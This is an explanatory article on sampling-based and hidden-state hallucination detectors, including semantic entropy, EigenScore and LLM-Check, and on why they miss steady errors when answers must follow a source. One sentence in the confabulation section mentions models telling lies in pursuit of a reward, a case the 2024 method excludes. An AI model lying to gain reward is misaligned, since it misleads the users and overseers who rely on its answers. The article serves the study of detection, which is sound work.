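# Semantic entropy, EigenScore and related hallucination detectors, and their limits when answers must follow a source

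## Arbitrary answers and unsupported answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent text that is false or unsupported by the material they were given. Such text is usually called a hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be higher when the answer is bad. Several well-known detectors compute this score by asking the model the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and EigenScore measures how much they differ in the numbers the model computes internally. Other detectors need only one run of the model.

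Asking a model the same question again is a good way to expose a guess, since guesses tend to change. But many systems now give the model a document along with the question, and users want the answer to follow the document. A model can depart from the document in the same way every time. Does a detector built to catch guesses also catch these departures?

### Sampling, entropy and the scoring of detectors

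A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The draws depend on a number called the random seed, so the same prompt can produce a different answer with a new seed. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the most likely tokens. When the temperature is near zero, the answer hardly changes between runs.

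To compute those probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, which researchers call the hidden state.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. If ten samples all give the same answer, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is about 0.69, and three equally common answers give about 1.10.

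In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's "parametric memory", what training has stored in its weights, with a store of text that people can inspect and replace. Here, "the source" means any document the model receives with the question, whether the system fetched it or the user pasted it in.

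Most studies grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result depends on how the study defines a bad answer. The same detector scores could yield an AUROC of 0.8 when "bad" means factually wrong and 0.5 when it means unsupported by the source.

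### Truth, support and repetition

People use "hallucination" for an answer that is false, that the source doesn't support, or that the model would not give again. In early work on text generation, the word mostly meant output unfaithful to a source, and it later came to include false statements about the world. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

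An answer can be true without being supported by the source it is supposed to follow. *HalluLens*, a benchmark paper by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a user who supplies a document saying the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where the games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but a bad answer, because the user asked about the document. Bang and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, meaning output that is inconsistent with the input. (They call output that is inconsistent with the training data an extrinsic hallucination.) In their reverse example, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest summer host. That was false by the end of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned.

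An answer is supported, or grounded, when the source entails it, meaning that the answer would be true if everything in the source were true. Some benchmarks grade answers by this standard. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them, RAGTruth, for which human annotators marked every part of a response that conflicted with the supplied text or went beyond it. Even a true sentence counts as a hallucination in RAGTruth if the text does not support it.

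Benchmarks most often leave out whether a model repeats its answer when asked again. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) begins with a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman whose doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model both wrongly choose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version switched between answers while the other kept choosing tetracycline. A benchmark that marks each question once records the same error for both, although a doctor who asked twice would be warned about the version that switched.

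Ganesh and colleagues then tested what detection scores respond to, using four simple scores (semantic entropy was not among them) and three benchmarks. They averaged each score over the answers of each of 16 models. At the usual 5% threshold, the averages separated answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed from answers that did not in 11 of 12 comparisons, and right answers from wrong ones in 6 of 12. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the techniques detect consistency and not correctness. That seems a little strong, because the averages did separate right answers from wrong ones in half the comparisons and, as they acknowledge, averaging discards much of the information a score might carry. Still, the scores fairly clearly responded more to consistency than to correctness.

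Their test involved reordering or rewording the prompt, while semantic entropy and EigenScore keep the prompt fixed and vary only the random sampling. An answer can stay the same across seeds but change when the prompt is reworded, and in a RAG system the new wording may also retrieve a different document.

### Confabulation

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made semantic entropy widely known, aims to detect only one kind of hallucination. It calls these hallucinations confabulations, which are fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a question about a cancer drug. It sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and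 sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are identical each time.

They exclude errors that look similar to a user but have other causes:

- errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, as with common misconceptions;
- "lies" that a model tells in pursuit of a reward;
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the research group, OATML, warns that the method will not catch such cases. Farquhar says the same in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

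None of the exclusions concerns a source. A model that overrides a document with something it learned in training may well do so in every sample, and the error would then count as a consistent one. Farquhar and colleagues had little reason to consider this case because they withheld the passages that came with some of their questions to make those questions harder.

Later papers define "confabulation" differently. For Kim and colleagues, it is a confident error that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A wrong answer to the Sotorasib question is a semantic illusion in their scheme, because the same model can also get it right. Yarin Gal is an author of both this paper and the 2024 one. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts hallucinations by agreement among samples and by the model's confidence in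 its tokens, and "confabulation" is one of the four resulting categories. The 2024 sense, a wrong answer that is liable to change when the model is sampled again, matches what semantic entropy measures. Its counterpart is the steady error, a wrong or unsupported answer that comes back in nearly every sample.

### The clinic's opening hours

Suppose a notice on a clinic's door reads "Saturdays: open from 9". Someone gives a model the text of the notice, asks when the clinic opens on Saturdays, and samples three answers. If we set aside whether the answers are true, there are four simple outcomes.

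| | Steady: the same answer each time | Varied: the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the notice** | "9", "9", "9" | "9", "11", "9", where the notice also lists 11 o'clock for July |
| **Not supported by the notice** | "8", "8", "8" | "8", "10", "7" |

A measure of disagreement flags both rows of the right-hand column. It catches "8", "10", "7", as intended, but it also raises a false alarm over the notice with July hours, where the question did not specify a month and a line of the notice supports each answer. In the left-hand column the entropy is 0 in both rows, so the measure accepts "8" every time just as it accepts "9" every time. The model might always answer "8" because most clinics in its training data open at 8, or because this one used to.

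Moving the alarm threshold does not help much. The July answers have an entropy of 0.64 and the three guesses have 1.10, so a threshold of 1 would separate them in this case. But if the source also gave a third set of hours for December, and the model gave each of the three once, the supported answers would have an entropy of 1.10, the same as the guesses.

Whether an answer is true is separate from whether it is arbitrary or unsupported. Suppose the clinic moved its opening to 8 last week and nobody changed the notice, which still lists 9. Then "8" is true but unsupported, and "9" is supported but false. A detector graded on facts should flag "9", while one graded on the source should flag "8". Which answer counts as the error depends on what the user wanted, and resampling can't determine that.

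Real samples are also messier than the table, because one prompt can produce both good and bad answers. A model may answer "9", "9", "8", as with Sotorasib. Disagreement describes the whole set of answers rather than any one answer's support, so a high score here is a warning about the question, even when the user sees the supported "9".

### Real cases of the two failures

Cases similar to the false-alarm cell are well documented for questions without a source. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) assembled questions that have several right answers. One asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They used how often the facts occur together in text to estimate the proper share of each answer, which was roughly a third. A model that matched those shares exactly would make no mistakes, but its answers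 would have an entropy of 1.1, as high as that of the three guesses about the clinic.

Some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are reasonable replies. They found that error rates rose with semantic entropy when questions were unambiguous, but on highly ambiguous questions, answers with low and high entropy were wrong about equally often. One of their datasets is closer to the notice with two sets of hours because its uncertainty comes from conflicting evidence. For example, there is support for answering both yes and no to "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?"

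Steady errors are also easy to find. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a pilot study of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten sampled responses were identical. The share of steady errors is probably higher, because responses can have the same meaning without having the same words. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases in which all samples agreed in meaning were wrong. Either figure can be large while the other is small, because the first is a share of errors, which bears on how many a detector will miss, and the second is a share of unanimous answers, which bears on how far a user can trust a score of zero.

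Kim and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions without a source. For 62% of the questions that the models had got wrong, some change of wording, instruction or sampling setting recovered the right answer. For 36%, no change did, and the models never admitted doubt. That 36% may include questions where a model gave a different wrong answer each time, which a measure of disagreement would readily flag, so it should not be read as the share of questions that get the same wrong answer every time.

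The usefulness of these detectors therefore depends on how often real errors fall in each cell, and those frequencies may differ with and without a source. All three counts cover only incorrect answers, whereas the rows of the clinic table sort answers by whether the source supports them. A document in the prompt could make a model's answers more consistent by giving it something to copy, or less consistent by conflicting with what the model learned in training.

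## How semantic entropy is computed

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to handle answers that differ in wording but agree in meaning. The method groups sampled answers by meaning and then computes the entropy across the groups. For example, a model asked when a clinic opens might reply "9" in one sample and "It opens at nine" in the next. A detector that compared only the words would count two different answers, but semantic entropy puts both in the same group.

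### Meanings in place of words

A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The simplest measure of disagreement is the entropy of these probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure using the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now puts 90% of its probability on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

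Ignoring the wording could also discard useful evidence if, for example, models vary their phrasing more when they are about to be wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, first from the meanings of the samples and then with token probabilities added. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, adding token probabilities raised AUROC only from roughly 0.88 to 0.89. Variation in phrasing within a single meaning was only weakly related to correctness. So semantic entropy seems to lose little by ignoring wording, at least when the aim is to predict whether an answer is true.

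### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers to the same prompt at temperature 1 and compute the entropy from these. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and grade it for accuracy. The entropy therefore doesn't come from the answer a user would normally see.

The next step is to cluster the ten answers with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The model's input includes the question, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to the question about France. The first answer starts a cluster. The procedure then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and adds it to a matching cluster or starts a new one. The entailment model compares the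 answers only with each other, so it does not check them against a source even when the prompt contains one.

The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and takes the entropy of the totals. If x is the whole prompt, s an answer and c a cluster, the formulas are:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the answers s in c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the clusters c

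The method computes these sums over only the sampled answers, although in principle they cover every answer the model could give. It then rescales the cluster totals so that they add up to 1.

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.33 and a ten-token answer 0.11. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of adding them. Both answers then get a value of 0.8. Ten answers with that value would add up to 8, so the values must be rescaled to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalisation has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

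Some companies do not reveal their models' token probabilities. For these models the 2024 paper offers a discrete version, which only counts answers: the probability of a cluster is its share of the samples. If ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers in one cluster give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30, the highest score that ten answers can produce. The discrete version did about as well as the full one in the 2024 tests.

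The 2023 paper instead averaged −ln P over the clusters, which gave a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. For clusters with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 1.42, while weighting each cluster by its probability gives 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues report in their blog post that the weighted version worked much better. They also fixed bugs in how the earlier code handled tokens, which had made the 2023 results look worse than they should have.

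### Errors in the clusters

Poor clustering makes the entropy unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said 1 October 1998 and others said only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the procedure put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. The paper prints three of the samples, two with the full date and one with only the year. Their discrete entropy is 0.64, the same as for the supported answers about the clinic's July hours.

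The opposite error, grouping answers that differ in meaning, can hide a mistake. In the blog post's example, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, although they are different answers. Merging them lowers the entropy, so a model that sometimes gave one and sometimes the other would look more certain than it was.

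Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two datasets and found that, at ordinary temperatures, their entailment model correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing about 93% of the time on one dataset and 95% on the other. At a temperature of 1.5, many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage in the prompt, and accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 judgements. Raising the temperature to draw out more disagreement between answers can therefore make the entailment model's judgements less accurate.

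### Unseen meanings and cost

Ten samples will often miss a rare meaning; one with a probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of not appearing. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the discrete version of semantic entropy at ten samples with the full version at a hundred, and found that the discrete version was too low on average.

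Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. In the 7, 2 and 1 example, one answer in ten has a meaning that appeared once, so the standard method estimates that the sample covers 90% of what the model might say. An entropy formula that allows for this raises the score from 0.80 to about 1.00. McCabe and colleagues combine the ecological estimate with a measure of how similar the answers are, and their version came closer to the hundred-sample figure in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The ecological correction doesn't help when the model repeats the same error in all ten answers, because no meaning appears only once and the corrected entropy is still 0.

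A score that is too low can still rank questions well, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. This may be why drawing more samples helps so little. Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 samples and saw no significant improvement beyond ten, and Farquhar and colleagues say about five are plenty.

The whole procedure takes an estimated ten times as much computing as a single answer, mostly to generate the samples. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all have the same meaning and 45 if their meanings all differ, and each comparison runs in both directions. But a dedicated entailment model can make these comparisons with less computing, because it is much smaller than most of the models it checks. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the sampling with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy, which needed 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

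### Longer texts and the place of the source

Semantic entropy suits an answer that makes one claim. A biography makes many, and two good biographies of the same person will differ. If a model simply rewrote each sentence several times, one version might turn to the person's family and another to their career, and the entropy would mostly reflect the choice of topic. Farquhar and colleagues use a longer procedure, which they tested on biographies by OpenAI's GPT-4:

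1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model gives three short answers to each question.
4. The method computes the discrete entropy of those three answers plus the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The second step causes most of the errors, because the questions sometimes don't address the claim's main point. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since it needs 18 new answers per claim. The test biographies contained about seven claims each, so one biography required nearly 130 new answers.

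For these short answers, the researchers relaxed the clustering rule so that two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would have put the two BSkyB answers together, but it makes the order of the samples matter more. For example, the three samples might be "1998", "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates are compatible with it, so all three answers form one cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "2 October 1998" contradicts it and starts a second cluster, so the entropy is 0.64. Kuhn and colleagues noted that the order could affect their stricter rule too, but they saw no noticeable problem in practice.

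The model answers each new question from a prompt that contains the user's request, the text written so far and the new question. The prompt includes no source document because the biographies were not based on one. Applying the procedure to a summary would require deciding whether to add the summarized document to the prompt, and that choice changes what the score measures.

Suppose a summary of the clinic's notice gives the opening time as 8, but the notice gives it as 9. Without the notice, the model has to answer from its training and its own summary. If both lead it to answer 8, the three new answers match the claim, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. The method could also flag a summary that correctly copies the time from the notice, because a model with no training data about this clinic might guess three different opening times.

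When the prompt includes the notice, the new answers are effectively a second reading of it. If the model now answers 9 three times, those answers disagree with the claim of 8 and the entropy is 0.56, which could reveal a one-off error. If the model misreads the notice again, or relies on what it learned in training instead, it answers 8 three more times and the entropy returns to 0. Including the source is clearly better for checking a summary, but it helps only if the model follows the source the second time.

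Kuhn and colleagues tested single questions with and without a source passage. They gave their model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT, the relevant passage for questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short texts, but no passage for questions from TriviaQA. When the model answered wrongly, its ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings on TriviaQA and 1.77 on CoQA. The datasets differ in other ways, so the passage may explain only part of the gap.

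On CoQA, the wrongly answered questions averaged 1.77 meanings among their samples. Since every question has at least one meaning, more than a fifth of these questions must have had exactly one, and the discrete version would give all of those an entropy of 0. Some of them may not have been real errors, since the automatic grading matched human judgement on only 89% of the CoQA answers the researchers checked. Still, the average is early evidence that steady errors were fairly common when this model had a passage to read.

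### Graded similarity

Hard clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" mean the same thing. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses degrees of similarity instead. It puts the similarities in a matrix with one row and one column for each answer, and scales the matrix so that its diagonal entries add up to 1. The matrix's eigenvalues, which show how far the answers spread out in different directions, are never negative and also add up to 1, so one can take their entropy as if they were probabilities. This is the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ, where each λ is an eigenvalue.

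For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the answers have nothing in common, s is 0 and the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two hard clusters of equal size. If they are identical, s is 1 and the entropy is 0. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which seems a more sensible score for two versions of the same date. Nikitin and colleagues proved that ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of their measure, in which the matrix has a separate block for each cluster.

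An entailment model compares each pair of answers in both directions to fill the matrix, with entailment counted as 1, a neutral verdict as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. A further step spreads similarity along chains of answers, so two answers gain some similarity if both resemble a third. In tests on 60 combinations of model and dataset, nearly all without source passages, this measure beat semantic entropy more often than not. With Llama 2 70B, its AUROC was 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for semantic entropy. With Falcon 40B, semantic entropy was slightly ahead on questions from Google searches.

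Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let an answer belong partly to several groups, which removes the dependence on order. They also replace the von Neumann entropy with Rényi entropy, ln(Σ λ^α)/(1 − α), in which a higher α gives more weight to the dominant meanings. With α set to 2, as in their paper, eigenvalues of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.62 instead of 0.80 because the rare meanings count for less.

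Li and Du's method beat semantic entropy on each of four models, but only by 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC averaged over four datasets. Kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy on three of the models and slightly worse on the smallest. Li and Du's method gained little from more than ten samples. On the smallest model, its average AUROC was 0.73 with three samples and 0.81 with either ten or fifty.

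Graded similarity scores can be high even when answers are incompatible. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" look almost the same, but only the first is the target of Sotorasib. Li and Du combine an entailment model with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts on similar topics close together. When they relied almost entirely on the embeddings, AUROC fell by 0.014. They attribute this to embeddings treating related but incompatible answers as near agreement. *SAGE* (2026) addresses the problem by extracting each response's final answer and reducing the similarity of responses whose final answers differ. It uses the resulting entropy as a target for the uncertainty that a model states in words.

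Hallucination scores each seem to do well on some models and datasets and poorly on others, so *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines semantic entropy with scores based on similarity graphs and shared wording. The method compares a question's scores with those of questions the model answers correctly, and flags the question if its scores are unusually high.

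### Predicting the score from one run

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input, so that the detector needs no repeated sampling once it is in use. For each training question, they store a hidden state from one answer, then sample ten more answers and compute the semantic entropy of those ten. They label each question "high" or "low" using the cut-off that best divides the scores into two groups. The probe, a logistic regression, learns to predict this label from the stored hidden state, so nobody needs to mark the answers right or wrong.

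The probe can read the hidden state at the end of the answer or at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. At the end of short answers, it separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did slightly worse before the answer began. Some of the highest figures came from a biomedical dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions can have few different meanings, so a probe could score well there just by recognising the type of question.

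Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained on correctness labels. Both did about equally well on datasets seen in training. On other datasets, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. The entropy probes take less computation than semantic entropy computed from sampled answers, but they are less accurate.

In another experiment, the researchers added TriviaQA's source passages to the prompt. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data contained no passages. This is good evidence that the probe's estimates track the entropy when a source is present. It does not show that the probe can detect whether an answer follows the source, because a question that the model misreads the same way in all ten samples still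 gets the label "low". *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds such probes to ReDeEP, an existing detector for retrieval-augmented generation, so the entropy estimate is only one part of its score.

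## How EigenScore and other hidden-state detectors are computed

Semantic entropy relies on a separate entailment model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. EigenScore instead compares the hidden states that the language model computed while writing the answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the score in *INSIDE* because they thought some information about meaning is lost when a model turns its hidden states into words. Other detectors apply similar mathematics to the tokens of a single answer, or train a classifier on the hidden states, so they need only one run of the model. EigenScore and these other detectors all need access to hidden states, which companies with closed models do not usually release.

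### From ten answers to one score

Chen and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.5. From each answer they keep one vector, the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer, which has 4,096 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In their tests, layers near the beginning or end of the model worked much worse, and averaging the vectors of all the tokens worked worse than using the last token's vector.

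The next step, called centring, subtracts from each vector the average of its own numbers. The method then takes the dot product of every pair of centred vectors. With K answers, this gives a K by K matrix, C. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each vector, and the other entries show how similar each pair is. The score is

EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(C + αI) = (1/K) Σ ln λ

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the K eigenvalues λ of C + αI, and α is 0.001. If two answers are identical, C has an eigenvalue of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Adding α to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by 0.001 and keeps the score finite.

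For example, suppose two answers have centred vectors of length 1 with correlation ρ, which is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The eigenvalues are then 1 + ρ + α and 1 − ρ + α.

| Correlation ρ | Eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.001 and 0.001 | −3.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.901 and 0.101 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.501 and 0.501 | −0.14 |
| 0 | 1.001 and 1.001 | 0.00 |

Most of the score's range lies between correlations of 0.9 and 1, so a slight difference between two nearly identical answers changes the score far more than the difference between loosely related and unrelated answers. The lowest possible score also depends on α. If α were a millionth, two identical answers would score −6.56.

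### Sensitivity to wording

Chen and colleagues say that comparing answers by their hidden states effectively solves the problem of answers that differ in wording but not in meaning. Their own worked examples suggest that it does so only in part. (The scores they print for these examples use base-10 logarithms, so they are smaller in size than natural logarithms would give.)

For a question about when the Catholic Church stopped saying mass in Latin, nine of the ten answers give 1969, in wordings such as "1969", "in 1969" and "1969 when the second vatican council was held", and one gives 1965. For a question about who said "have you no sense of decency", five answers name Joseph Welch, four name Joseph McCarthy and one names Stalin. Grouping the answers by the year or person they name gives a discrete semantic entropy of 0.33 for the first question and 0.94 for the second. EigenScore ranks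 the questions in the opposite order, with −1.59 for the first and −1.85 for the second. The threshold was −1.74, so EigenScore flagged the near-unanimous answers and accepted the split ones.

Exact repeats explain much of this, because a repeated string produces the same vector and adds no new direction to the matrix. Each repeat therefore leaves one eigenvalue at the floor of 0.001. The answers about the mass contain six distinct strings and have six eigenvalues above the floor, while the answers about the quotation have five of each. So a model that alternates between "1969" and "in 1969" gets a higher score than one that always writes "1969".

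In these two cases the verdicts happened to match the benchmark, which marks 1969 as wrong and Welch as right, so wording might provide some useful evidence. It seems unlikely to help much in general, though, because Liang and colleagues found that variation in phrasing was only weakly related to correctness.

### The link to Gaussian entropy

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by comparing it with differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix S, the differential entropy is

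½ ln det S + (d/2)(ln 2π + 1).

The second term is constant, so the entropy rises and falls with the log determinant. If the vectors of a model's answers followed a Gaussian distribution, a larger log determinant would mean more varied answers.

Assuming that the answer vectors follow a Gaussian distribution is a strong assumption for short answers. A model that alternates between "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" produces two tight groups of vectors, not a single bell curve. Also, ten vectors can vary in at most nine directions, so their covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has a determinant of 0, and the entropy formula, which takes the log of the determinant, gives minus infinity. EigenScore avoids this by using a 10 by 10 matrix and adding α to its diagonal.

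EigenScore also centres the vectors differently from an ordinary covariance matrix. It subtracts each vector's own average rather than the average answer, so whatever the answers have in common stays in the matrix. Subtracting the average answer would leave only the differences between answers, and ten identical answers would give a matrix of zeros. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives "the detroit red wings" all ten times, but the largest eigenvalue is 5.24, none of which reflects disagreement.

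The length of the vectors therefore affects the score even when all the answers agree. Ten answers of "freddie mercury" score −2.63 and ten of "Edward Kenway" score −2.67. The gap is tiny because length affects only one of the ten eigenvalues when the answers agree. It affects more of them when the answers differ. In the two-answer example, doubling the length of both vectors at a correlation of 0.5 raises the score from −0.14 to 1.24, above the score for two unrelated vectors of length 1. The Gaussian formula is better understood as a motivation for EigenScore than as a derivation of it.

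### Feature clipping and steady errors

Like semantic entropy, EigenScore can give a wrong answer the same score as a correct one. The Detroit Red Wings answer is wrong, since the Montreal Canadiens have won the most Stanley Cups, and it scores −2.63. Ten correct answers of "electors" to a question about the Holy Roman Empire get the same score.

Chen and colleagues tried to address this with feature clipping. They noticed that the second-to-last layer often contains extreme values, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Their method keeps a running store of the hidden states of 3,000 tokens. For each position in the vector, it finds the range that excludes the highest and lowest 0.2% of stored values, and sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. Clipping happens while the model is generating text, so it changes the answers and can produce disagreement where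 they would otherwise all have agreed.

Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC only slightly, by 0.006 to 0.012 across four combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain for any detector was 0.018, for one that compares the wording of the answers. When the researchers set the clipping limits from the current question alone, AUROC was about 0.01 lower than without clipping. These figures cover all questions, so they do not show what share of steady errors clipping exposed.

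The paper gives three examples of what clipping does to a unanimous set:

- Asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky", the model first answered "freddie mercury" every time. With clipping, one answer in ten named the right singer, Clare Torry. The score rose only to −2.38, so the method still missed the error.
- Asked for the top five wine-producing states, the model went from always answering California to a mixture that included Washington and New York. The score rose to −1.32 and the method flagged the answer.
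- Asked "who are you in assassin's creed 4", the model went from always answering Edward Kenway to naming several characters. The score rose to −1.68, just enough for a flag.

The paper counts the last two as successes, but Edward Kenway is the game's main character, and the benchmark's reference answer, "third-person perspective", doesn't answer the question. California is the largest wine producer in the United States, and the reference answer, Washington, is no more complete as a list of five. In both cases, clipping arguably made a model less confident in a good answer. This is a general risk because clipping can't distinguish wrong unanimous answers from right ones.

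### Different methods with the same name

Papers that report results for "EigenScore" have not all computed the same thing. The implementation in the uncertainty library LM-Polygraph (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*) follows the original closely, using the last generated token, the middle layer and an α of 0.001. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) instead takes the hidden states from the final layer, where the original paper found the score worked much worse. Aiersilan also subtracts the average answer, as in an ordinary covariance matrix, and divides the matrix by the number of features.

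Aiersilan reports AUROC values between 0.43 and 0.53 for this version, which is no better than chance. The choice of layer may have contributed, but the test design made such a result almost inevitable. Each detector has to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. EigenScore ignores the supplied answer and is computed from ten fresh answers to the question, so the right and wrong answers get roughly the same score. Aiersilan also makes this point, and does not treat the result as evidence against sampling methods in general.

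*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) makes a different change to EigenScore, which it uses as a baseline. GPT-3 generated the sampled answers, but its hidden states are not public, so the researchers computed the score with Llama 2 7B. The score therefore describes how Llama 2 represents GPT-3's answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 detectors under a single protocol because differences in models, prompts and sampling settings make published results hard to compare. A low baseline figure for EigenScore is therefore weak evidence that the method performs poorly unless the paper specifies which layer, token and centring it used.

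### Scores from a single answer

Sriramanan and colleagues designed LLM-Check to judge one finished answer without sampling any others. A model processes the prompt and the answer together in one pass, and the method collects the hidden state of every token at a chosen layer. These vectors form a matrix H with one column for each of the m tokens. The Hidden Score is

(1/m) ln det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ ln σ

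where the sum runs over the m singular values σ of H, which measure how far the tokens spread out in different directions. This is the same kind of log determinant as in EigenScore, but it compares the tokens within one text instead of comparing several answers. There is no centring. The method treats a higher score as a sign of hallucination.

A second measure, the Attention Score, uses attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. For each token, the model assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, which sum to 1. The score averages the logarithm of the weight each token receives from itself. For all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, it takes 0.22 seconds per example to compute, compared with 2.72 seconds for the Hidden Score.

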